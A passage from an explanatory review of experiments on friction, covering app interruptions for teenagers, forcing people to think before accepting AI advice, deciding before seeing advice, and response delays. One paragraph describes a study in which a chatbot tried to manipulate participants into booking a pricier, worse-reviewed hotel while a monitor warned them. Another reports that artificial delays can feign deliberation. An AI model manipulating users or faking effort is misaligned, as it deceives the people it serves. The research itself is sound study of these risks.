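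The study also cannot separate the effect of planning or waiting from that of the option to cancel. All three groups could cancel when the app interrupted them, but the planning and waiting groups had that option every time they opened an app, while the reflection group had it only every fifth time. The result is therefore consistent with the finding by Grüning and colleagues that the option to cancel accounts for most of the effect. A trial that gave everyone this option at every opening, and varied only what came before it, would settle this.

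### Less use, or use that people prefer

The Danish teenagers' satisfaction with social media, sense of social connection and fear of missing out did not change. Since they gave up around an hour a day, this is good evidence that they lost little from the interruptions. But they did not report greater well-being or more control over their use. The only notable improvement was that the waiting group had a slightly weaker sense that they overused social media. Over four weeks, the results for these teenagers do not support the claim on one sec's research page that the app "significantly improves life satisfaction".

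Only 208 of the 269 participants completed the final survey, and 70% of the sample were girls. All had volunteered in return for a gift card worth 400 kroner (about €54). The app recorded only the social media apps that participants had linked to it on their phones, so it would have missed any use they shifted to a laptop.

Some of the reduction may be worthwhile regardless of what the teenagers thought of it. Planning and waiting each cut social media use during school hours by 40%, or about 19 minutes a day. The gap between the last use at night and the first use the next day grew by around 15 minutes. The authority calls this gap "potential sleep" because it did not measure sleep.

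A trial of a different app, Wellspent, did include a control group. Its users set time limits for the social media apps they found most problematic, and a full-screen message encouraged them to stop when they reached a limit. According to *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, they spent less time on those apps than the control group but did not gain confidence in their ability to manage their use (self-efficacy). As with one sec, the app may help people while it is running without making them better at stopping on their own.

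The same interruption also affects people differently. In the Danish trial, planning reduced use more among teenagers with low self-control (36%) than among those with high self-control (25%), while waiting reduced use slightly more among those with high self-control (39%, against 32%). *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, a dissertation on one sec, reports that in a field study of 1,809 users, traits such as self-awareness and cognitive reflection predicted how people responded, while broad personality traits predicted very little.

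All these tools interrupt wanted and unwanted sessions alike. One user in the study by Haliburton and colleagues left Snapchat off the list of apps to interrupt because taking a quick photo with it couldn't wait. Another struggled with Instagram because friends' messages arrived in the same app as the feed. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) criticizes existing tools for responding to how long or how often people use an app rather than to their state of mind. It tries to predict which sessions people will regret, using information about the situation and data from wearable sensors.

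Zheng and Choe asked 37 Android users about their intentions over at least two weeks, compared the answers with what the users then did, and explored whether software could predict mismatches as they happened. They did not test an intervention, so it is still an open question whether a pause works better when it appears only in sessions that people want to end.

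## The 2021 experiment on forcing thought before AI advice is accepted

Researchers can mark an AI's suggestion right or wrong, which they cannot do with an hour of scrolling on social media. An experiment on AI advice can therefore count both the mistakes an interruption prevents and the correct suggestions it leads people to reject. Buçinca and colleagues published such an experiment in 2021, and papers from five years later still cite it as evidence that forcing people to think reduces overreliance on AI.

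Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose the ingredient to remove from a list of about ten, and its replacement from a second list of the same length. Random guessing would identify the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time. The researchers chose food because judges and doctors are expensive to recruit, while most adults can make a reasonable attempt at questions about food.

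The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control how often it made mistakes and what kind. It identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second-most carbohydrates, which was always a low-carbohydrate food. For example, it might miss the rice in a meal of rice, chicken and broccoli, and suggest replacing the broccoli. People could catch the mistake by comparing the photograph with the AI's list of recognised ingredients.

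The choice of replacement was harder to judge. To rank the options, the researchers first measured how similar two ingredients taste:

F = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

*A* and *B* are the sets of flavour molecules in the two ingredients, so *F* is the number of molecules they share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. The researchers combined *F* with the reduction in carbohydrates by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. Only the top-ranked replacement counted as correct, so a participant could swap the rice for something sensible and still get the question wrong. The choice of which ingredient to remove is therefore the better test of whether people noticed the AI's mistakes.

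The researchers recruited 260 adults in the United States through Mechanical Turk. They paid each person $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work and gave a $3 bonus to the best performer in each of three batches. Each person answered 26 questions in two blocks of 13, using a different design in each block. The first question in each block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the remaining twelve. The final sample was 199 people, because the researchers excluded 49 who had removed ingredients that weren't on the plate in more than 55% of their answers and 12 who had used only designs that the paper does not report.

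### The six designs

People in the no-AI group saw only the photograph and the two lists. Two other designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and its four best replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. One of these two designs also showed how confident the AI was whenever the AI was unsure.

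The three forcing designs contained the same suggestion and explanation but changed when people saw them:

- In the request design, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- In the decide-first design, people answered without help, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- In the waiting design, the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Buçinca and colleagues expected more thought in each case. People who asked for a suggestion would be more likely to engage with it, people who had already answered would wonder why the AI disagreed, and people who had to wait would form their own guess and check the explanation against it. However, the experiment recorded answers and ratings, which cannot confirm that people thought in these ways.

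Later accounts sometimes get the designs wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes them as requiring people to consider why the AI's suggestion might be wrong, which none of them did. *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, mentions a checklist and a timer that stops people from answering too quickly. The experiment had no checklist, and its timer delayed the AI's suggestion. Readers could easily credit the results to people explicitly questioning the AI, which the experiment did not test.

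### When the AI was wrong

The table gives the results for the ingredient to remove. It groups the two explanation designs together and the three forcing designs together, as in the study's main analysis.

| Ingredient to remove | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
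| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

On questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, but only 8% of the time when they saw the suggestion with an explanation. Forcing them to think before accepting the advice raised this to 27%, recovering a little under half of the loss.

When forcing people to think first stopped them from following a wrong AI suggestion, they generally gave the right answer instead, and the rate of other mistakes barely changed. If forcing had only made them suspicious of the AI, more of them would probably have rejected its suggestion and then guessed wrong.

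The drop in overreliance from 64% to 48% has a Cohen's d of 0.36, and the rise in correct answers has a d of 0.66. Both are larger than the 0.27 that Fazio found for false headlines, but the comparison doesn't mean much because her participants rated how willing they were to share a headline, while these participants gave answers that were right or wrong.

Even with forcing, people followed wrong suggestions almost half the time. Some would have made a mistake anyway, since 51% did so without AI, and a few might have picked the same ingredient as the AI on their own. The gap between 27% correct with forcing and 49% correct without AI is therefore a better measure of the remaining harm.

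The results are weaker when both choices are counted. When the AI was wrong, people made both choices correctly 3% of the time with explanations and 9% with forcing, compared with 18% without AI. The improvement over explanations was statistically significant. But the share of people who followed the AI's whole suggestion fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The claim that forcing reduced overreliance therefore depends on the results for the choice of which ingredient to remove.

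The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, but this is weak evidence that they worked equally well. The main analysis covers 663 answers to wrong suggestions. At three per block, that makes 221 blocks, or about 44 on average for each of the five designs with AI. With so few people using each design, even a fairly large difference could have failed to reach significance.

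The experiment had no time-matched control, so a difference between the decide-first and waiting designs would have been informative. In the request design, people who never clicked the button would have avoided every wrong suggestion because they never saw one, and the reported results do not separate them from people who read a suggestion and rejected it.

### When the AI was right

Across all questions, people removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% of the time with explanations. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing would improve overall performance, but they report that it did not. Since forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong, it probably did some harm when the AI was right.

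The paper doesn't give accuracy for the questions on which the AI was right, but readers can estimate it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so:

overall accuracy = 0.25 × accuracy when the AI was wrong + 0.75 × accuracy when it was right

Solving for the last term gives:

- Explanations: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 ≈ 0.72
- Forcing: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 ≈ 0.67
- No AI: (0.42 − 0.25 × 0.49) / 0.75 ≈ 0.40

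The figures of about 72%, 67% and 40% are approximate, calculated from rounded averages that the researchers had already adjusted with a statistical model. The overall average for each of the two kinds of AI design also has a standard error of two percentage points, so the gap between 72% and 67% could be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction.

For someone answering twelve questions, being made to think before accepting the AI's advice would add a little over half a correct answer across the three questions where the AI was wrong, and take away a little under half across the nine where it was right. With a more accurate AI, the losses would have a larger effect on the total score.

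Out of 100 questions, the same arithmetic gives about 23 mistakes when the AI was wrong and 21 when it was right for people who saw explanations. With forcing, the figures were about 18 and 25. So underreliance was as much of a problem in this experiment as overreliance. A participant who accepted every suggestion would have removed the right ingredient 75% of the time, which is better than the average in every group.

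*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) says the experiment found that forcing thought also reduced reliance on correct suggestions, leaving people no different from those without AI. The estimate above is consistent with that reduction, but Buçinca and colleagues did not report testing it. The comparison with the no-AI group is mistaken, because people in the forcing designs did significantly better than that group over all the questions and significantly worse when the AI was wrong.

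### Whether people disliked the designs that helped

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance. After each block, participants rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs | Explanation and forcing differ significantly? |
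|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 | No |
| Trusts the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 | No |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 | No |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 | Yes |

People found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Forcing did not make the task feel harder, and people still preferred it to having no AI. The ratings did not differ significantly among the three forcing designs, so there is no reliable ranking by dislike to compare with how well each design worked. According to Communications of the ACM, Buçinca said that participants disliked the interventions, which is a stronger claim than these averages support.

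The evidence for the trade-off is largely correlations between people's ratings and their performance. People who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong and tended to follow its wrong suggestions. People who were keener to use the system also did worse on those questions, while people who found the task more difficult were better at spotting the right ingredient.

Correlations like these could arise even if nobody minded the friction. Some people trust AI more than others whatever design they use, and they will accept more of its mistakes. Participants also gave their ratings after answering the questions, and someone who has just noticed that the AI overlooked a bowl of rice has good reason to trust it less. In that case, catching the mistake would explain the low rating, rather than any dislike of the design.

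People who were less keen to use the system also found the right ingredient more often when the AI was right. Friction is unlikely to explain this, since it probably made people slightly less accurate on those questions. Perhaps people who are good at the task need an assistant less.

Trust ratings are a poor guide to whether people make good decisions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. They distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and argue that someone can trust a system highly without assessing its advice.

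Buçinca and colleagues worry that people will resist using systems they find less usable. They suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where a model predicts that it would substantially improve the decision. This would also limit the downside of forcing on questions where the AI is right, but the system would need a way to identify doubtful advice.

### People who enjoy thinking and people who don't

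Need for cognition is a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Earlier research suggested that people who score high benefit more from demanding software, so Buçinca and colleagues checked whether forcing would widen the gap between high and low scorers. Participants answered a four-item questionnaire after the first block, and the researchers split them at the median score. The table shows how each half did when the AI was wrong.

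| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition: explanations | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: explanations | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Made both choices correctly | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

All three changes were significant in the high-scoring half, but only the rise in right ingredients was significant in the low-scoring half. The researchers conclude that forcing was more beneficial for people with a high need for cognition.

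This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. An effect can be significant in one group but not in another even when the two effects are about the same size, so the researchers needed to test the difference between them, and they report no such test. People in both halves improved at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points. Overreliance fell by 20 points in one half and 13 in the other. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating the four averages as independent, puts the uncertainty on that seven-point difference at about ten points, so the two halves may well have benefited equally.

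People who enjoy thinking also overrelied more. With explanations, they followed 77% of the wrong suggestions, against 50% for the half who scored lower on enjoyment of thinking, and forcing reduced their rate only to 57%. But the low-scoring half didn't necessarily have better judgment. They made other mistakes on 38% or 39% of the questions where the AI was wrong, compared with about 15% for the high-scoring half, and they did worse over all the questions (44% against 67%). Some of them may have paid little attention to either the AI or the plate. If so, there was less overreliance for forcing to reduce.

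The high-scoring half also provides the best evidence that people dislike designs that help them. Their trust fell from 3.89 with explanations to 3.56 with forcing, and their wish to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Both drops were significant, and overreliance fell in the same group. In the low-scoring half, forcing made no significant difference to any rating. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that people who get less enjoyment from thinking might benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it, but they did not test a stricter version.

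Other researchers have built on the idea that forcing suits people who enjoy thinking. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* repeats it as an established finding and cites it as one reason to consider need for cognition when adapting AI support to each person.

Later evidence on need for cognition is mixed. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people high and low in this trait who judged loan applications with AI help. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that people with a high need for cognition gained more from AI explanations.

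### Limits of the meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues point out that they tested a single, low-stakes task. They expect the results to generalise, because experts making critical decisions also take mental shortcuts. But experts differ from these participants in what they know and in the consequences they face for a mistake, and either difference could change how they respond to a forced delay.

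The session was also too short to show whether people get used to forcing. Facebook users cancelled far fewer shares by the tenth time they saw a warning. Similarly, someone who has to enter a first answer fifty times a day may start entering one without thinking. Each participant used two designs in a row, so a person who began with the decide-first design might have kept deciding for themselves in the second block. That would make the designs look more alike than they are.

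The simulated AI always made the same kind of mistake, and the evidence against it was always in the photograph. When a chatbot invents a court case, the user has no comparable evidence in front of them.

The experiment excluded people who kept removing ingredients that weren't on the plate. This was reasonable, since they got every question wrong, but they made up 19% of recruits. A real product would have careless users too, and the experiment cannot show whether forcing them to think first would make them more careful or only slow them down.

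Most of these limits are common in the field. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices and seven used a simulated AI. The studies also tried many ways of improving reliance besides forcing thought. Seven found a positive effect, five a negative one, and six no clear effect.

### Later tests of the idea

More recent experiments have changed the task and the forcing step, so they test the general idea rather than repeat the original study. The results for deciding before seeing the AI's advice are encouraging. One example is *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a 2026 randomised experiment with trainee teachers.

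Withholding part of an explanation has worked less well. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, published in 2025, tested whether people would think harder if they had to work out the missing parts themselves. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. All of them saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

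Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence and stop checking. The type of task may explain the difference. An explanation of a route or a spelling correction could let people check the answer directly, whereas an estimate of flavour similarity doesn't reveal that the AI has overlooked the rice.

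*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested forcing thought in longer conversations with a chatbot that tried to manipulate people, for instance by steering them towards a more expensive hotel with worse reviews. A second program monitored the conversation. It showed some of the 150 participants a warning they could dismiss, while others had to write a response to the warning. Two further groups learned about manipulation beforehand, one of them with a writing exercise, and a control group had no help.

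People in the control group followed 71.7% of the chatbot's recommendations. The warning alone reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. The writing exercise beforehand made no difference, with 59.3% for those who did it and 60.0% for those who only read the briefing.

The researchers had predicted that a warning with a written response would work best. They suggest that writing may have used up attention that people needed for judging the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Its forcing step was also added to a warning that already told people what to look for, while participants in the meal experiment had to find the AI's mistakes themselves.

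## Answering before seeing the AI's answer

The meal experiment had too few people to tell whether deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion worked better than the other two forcing designs. Other researchers have compared deciding first with the usual order, in which people see the advice before forming a view.

### Anchoring and commitment

Suppose a shop manager has to forecast how many boxes of a product she will sell next week, and an AI system predicts 140. If she sees this figure before making her own forecast, it is likely to become an anchor, pulling her estimate towards it. She thinks of reasons to expect about 140, takes a little off for bad weather and settles on 130. Without help she might have said 100, but she never finds that out, so she doesn't notice how far her own judgment was from the AI's.

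If she writes down 100 first, she can see a gap of 40. Either her forecast or the system's leaves something out, so she has a reason to look for it. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about writing, that having your own position gives you something to evaluate the AI's output against. Deciding first also keeps the two forecasts independent. If she and the system make different kinds of mistakes, averaging their forecasts cancels some of the error, but less of it once the system's figure has influenced hers.

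However, her own 100 can become an anchor too. Once she has committed to it, she may look for reasons to keep it, and keeping it when the AI is right would be underreliance. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research on why people find decisions hard to reverse, including confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It also cites a finding that people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even though reversing improved the outcome.

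### Weight of advice

Researchers can measure how far people move towards advice if they record an answer before and after it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual procedure, called the judge-advisor system: a person makes a prediction, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision. When the answers are numbers, the standard measure is:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

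If the manager starts at 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 110, the weight is (110 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it completely gives 1. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first answer, because the formula then divides by zero.

Whether a low weight is good depends on the quality of the advice. The best weight for a particular case is the one calculated with the true value in place of the final answer. If the manager goes on to sell 130 boxes, the best weight was 0.75, and she should have moved much further. If she sells 104, it was 0.1, and she moved too far. The best weight is below 0.5 only when the truth is closer to her first answer than to the advice, which means the advice was worse than her own answer. A design that lowers the weight in every case will therefore help people with a poor AI and harm people with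 a good one.

The average weight a person gives to advice can also mislead. Someone who fully adopts the AI's answer half the time and ignores it otherwise has an average weight of 0.5, and so does someone who always moves halfway to the AI's answer. The first person could be excellent at spotting bad advice or could be choosing at random.

### Predicting missed court dates and loan defaults

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested when to show people advice from risk assessments, which are statistical models that estimate the chance of a bad outcome. They recruited 1,156 people through Mechanical Turk to estimate the chance that criminal defendants would miss court or get arrested again before trial, and another 732 to estimate the chance that borrowers would default on a loan. Each person judged 40 real cases with known outcomes.

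The models were simple by current standards, using five facts about each defendant and seven about each loan. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who didn't, the defendant model would rate the one who broke them as riskier about 66% of the time.

Some participants answered without an algorithm, and some saw the algorithm's estimate alongside the case. Others gave their own estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then answered again. Green and Chen scored each answer as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. Answering 50% every time would score 0.75.

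| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's estimate shown with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Decide first: initial answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Decide first: final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People scored best in both tasks when they decided before seeing the estimate, but the advantage over showing them the estimate from the start was tiny, with a Cohen's d of 0.03 for defendants and 0.05 for loans. They still did worse than the algorithm alone.

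Most of the improvement over having no algorithm was already present in people's initial answers, before they saw the algorithm's estimate for that case. Green and Chen suggest that seeing the estimates for earlier cases had trained them. Initial answers about defendants improved over the 40 cases, and initial answers about loans improved sharply after the first case. This benefit would probably be smaller for someone who asks an AI about a different subject each time.

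Having their own answer to compare with the algorithm's did not help people recognise good advice. Because the answers were percentages, not simply right or wrong, Green and Chen checked whether the algorithm's more accurate estimates influenced people more. They found no such relationship in either task among people who decided first. These people also had the worst opinions of the algorithm when it had been most accurate on the cases they saw.

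Deciding first did reduce racial bias. When people saw the algorithm's risk estimate with the case, and it was higher than the estimate they would have given alone, its influence was 0.50 on predictions about Black defendants and 0.12 on predictions about white defendants. Deciding first cut this gap from 0.38 to 0.07.

Part of that drop may come from how Green and Chen measured influence. For people who decided first, they measured it from each person's own initial answer, so any bias already in that answer would not count. For everyone else, they measured it from the average answer of people with no algorithm. But they also compared final answers directly with the algorithm's estimates, which avoids this problem, and by that measure the racial gap fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6.

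### Radiologists who recorded their findings first

Fogliato and colleagues tested the same idea on experts. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and say which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses, clicked a button to see the AI's results, and could then revise. The AI, an image-recognition system that Mars was considering using, flagged a finding when it calculated a likelihood of at least 60%. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a separate panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

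| | AI shown immediately | Own findings first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only for findings on which radiologists usually agree.

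As in the meal experiment, deciding first appeared to help when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. But the differences in accuracy are small, and with 19 participants they could easily be due to chance. The AI was right on 94% of all findings, so any loss on those would count heavily toward overall accuracy.

The evidence of commitment is stronger. The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and they revised about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They ended up disagreeing with the AI on 11% of findings and were 90% accurate, against 94% for the AI. Each finding was a yes-or-no question, so exactly one side was right in each disagreement, and the rounded figures imply that it was the AI about two-thirds of the time.

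Some of this resistance may have been justified. The researchers chose images on which the panel had disagreed most, so the majority view was not always reliable. The radiologists also had to reopen a diagnosis they had just finished, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest that this effort made the advice easier to disregard.

Radiologists anchored less on the AI when a finding needed immediate care. When the AI flagged such a finding, they reported it 67% of the time if they saw the AI's answer from the start and 65% if they decided first. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the critical diagnoses.

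Those who decided first also rated the AI lower for speeding up their work, at 2.5 out of 7 against 4.2 in the other group. Yet both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. A designer who relied on the ratings would conclude that deciding first slowed people down, when it apparently didn't.

### Doctors working with a stronger AI

Koshy, Olson and colleagues describe a more recent trial in which 70 clinicians used a system built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. The AI's assessment came before the clinician's in one group and after it in the other.

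According to *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier report on the trial, clinicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first. Clinicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians did 8.9% better when the AI answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%).

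The AI alone scored 87%, well above clinicians without it. Seeing answers that accurate first will usually improve people's own answers, so it makes sense that deciding first brought no overall benefit. The advantage on diagnosis and next steps comes from one part of the score and needs to be confirmed in another trial.

The veterinary radiologists held to their first answers, but professionals do not always do so. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an initial assessment, saw the AI's, and then moved about halfway towards it on average (a weight of advice of 0.51). A numerical assessment can shift part of the way towards the AI's, whereas a radiologist who has marked a finding as absent can only keep or reverse that answer. The experts gave the AI's advice more weight under time pressure, even though they had already formed a view.

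### When time is short

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied both the order and the time available. They asked 393 people to imagine being on a city council that had to accept or reject a company's offer to deal with water the company had contaminated. Participants read seven documents, some of them biased or irrelevant, and wrote an essay explaining their decision. They had either 30 minutes or 10, which pilot participants had found rushed.

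Some people could use a chatbot only in the first third of that time, some only in the last third, some throughout and some not at all. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had access to all seven documents. Essays earned points for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgment of whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for invented claims, repetition and writing errors.

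| Average essay score | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in the first third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Chatbot throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Chatbot in the last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| No chatbot | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. Of those who got it late, 38% said they had made little or no use of it. When people had 30 minutes, those who began alone had higher averages.

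The effect of when people got access to the chatbot clearly depended on how much time they had, but the harm from early access is less certain. Zhi and colleagues state in their abstract that access from the start impaired performance when time was sufficient, but at 30 minutes no two groups differed by a statistically significant amount in essay score. The evidence is firmer for memory, where people who had the chatbot throughout recalled the main idea of about two documents, compared with three for people without it, a statistically significant difference.

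The early and late groups both had the chatbot for a third of the time and worked alone for the rest, so a shortage of time to think can't explain the gap between them at 30 minutes. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the early group had become anchored. Compared with people who had 10 minutes, the early group at 30 minutes produced only 0.28 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them, while the late group produced 1.80 more. Many people with early access asked the chatbot to summarise documents or check facts, and most did not ask it to write the essay or make the decision for them, so even a summary may narrow what people go on to consider.

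Late access to the chatbot also made essays less one-sided than no access did. When participants had 30 minutes, the average gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer was 3.42 in the late-access group and 4.41 in the group without the chatbot. Eight people who had initially argued only against the offer added points in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's answers. Adding these points may have been easier than reversing a diagnosis, because people could do it without giving up their conclusion.

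The experiment measured how well people reasoned rather than whether they accepted wrong output. In testing, Zhi and colleagues found no case in which the chatbot misrepresented a document, so the results provide little evidence about overreliance. But they suggest that an accurate AI can still limit people's thinking if they use it first.

Zhi and colleagues propose that chatbots ask for people's initial thoughts before helping. They also suggest that the software ask how much time the user has, since asking for initial thoughts could hurt someone with ten minutes left before a deadline. Chen and Gero built a chatbot that asks for a draft answer first (*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, 2026).

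## Waiting for the AI compared with working while one waits

A chatbot that asks people for a draft before it helps also makes them wait for its answer, and the wait alone might improve their decisions. This matters to designers because any system can add a delay, but it is much harder to check that someone has thought about a question.

Suppose the shop manager's system takes 30 seconds to show its forecast of 140 boxes. She might use the time to work out her own figure, or she might check her phone. She might also take the delay as a sign that the calculation is thorough, or that the system is having trouble.

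If a user works out her own figure while she waits for the AI's forecast, she should get better at telling good forecasts from bad ones. If she takes the delay as a sign of care, she should follow both good and bad forecasts more, and if she takes it as a sign of trouble, she should follow both less. If she checks her phone, the delay should change little apart from her mood. An experiment can therefore separate better judgment from a general change in trust only if it includes both good and bad forecasts.

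### Slow algorithms

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* that a word processor should respond quickly, but a system that helps decide whether someone gets parole might be better slow. They found that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it responded more slowly.

*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020), the lead author's master's thesis, describes online and in-person experiments on this question. People did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm, and different groups waited different lengths of time for the advice. The thesis reports that people followed good algorithms more, and bad ones somewhat less, when the advice came more slowly.

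The result suggests that people used the time to think, because a general rise in trust would have led them to follow the bad algorithms more too, and a general fall would have led them to follow the good ones less. In interviews, participants often said they had spent the wait comparing how they and the algorithm each arrived at an estimate. People may remember a wait as more thoughtful than it was, but their account fits what they did.

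However, recognising a bad algorithm is different from catching an occasional mistake by a good one. The man whose app confuses cauliflower with rice has to notice one error from a system that is usually right. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment comes closer to testing this, but the result was inconclusive.

Other experiments have found that slowness makes people trust an algorithm less. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, showed people quick and slow predictions about subjects such as sport, sales and students' success, supposedly made by an algorithm or a person. According to Maastricht University's *A system’s response time and its psychological consequences*, 1,928 participants made 14,184 judgments and consistently rated an algorithm's slow predictions lower in quality than its quick ones.

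Efendić and colleagues' explanation is that participants took a slow response as a sign of effort, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. Because participants thought prediction was hard for people but easy for algorithms, they took effort as a sign of a better prediction only when a person made it.

People may also skip advice that takes too long to arrive. *Is it auto or manual?* describes an experiment in which participants judged moving dots and a recommendation loaded automatically after 1.8 or 2.8 seconds. With the shorter wait, they more often looked at the recommendation and disagreed with it. With the longer wait, some may have answered before the recommendation appeared. If so, the extra second made them more independent but also kept them from checking their answer against the recommendation.

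### A chatbot that pauses before answering

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested delays in a chatbot running on GPT-4o. They randomly assigned 240 American adults who regularly used AI assistants to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each reply. The rest of the reply appeared at the same speed for everyone. During the wait, people saw only a pulsing cursor.

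Each person did three tasks. Some had creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others had advice tasks, such as helping a coworker who struggled to focus at home.

The length of the wait made no detectable difference to how many prompts people sent, how often they copied the AI's text, or how demanding or frustrating they found the work. The type of task mattered more. People sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creative tasks and 5.1 for advice.

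The delay did change what people thought of the answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the AI's thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19), but usefulness ratings after 20 seconds did not differ significantly from those after either shorter wait. The other five ratings, including trust, did not differ.

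The differences are small, but the same model wrote all the answers, so people were probably responding to the delay. Of the 140 people who said they noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 63 said it made little or no difference. Some suspected a technical fault, including one who wondered whether their internet had cut out.

Only five people, all in the 9-second group, described using the time productively, for example by planning their next question or rereading the instructions. The true number may be higher, because the survey asked how the delay had influenced people rather than what they had done during it. Still, the result contrasts sharply with Park's interviews. People can make their own estimate from a picture while the algorithm works, but after asking a chatbot for a slogan they may feel that writing it is now the chatbot's job.

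If people mistake waiting time for careful reasoning, an artificial delay could make them more likely to accept a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues warn, on ethical grounds, that slowed responses can become "performative deliberation", a deceptive imitation of mental effort. They did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether the higher ratings led to overreliance.

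### Waiting outside the laboratory

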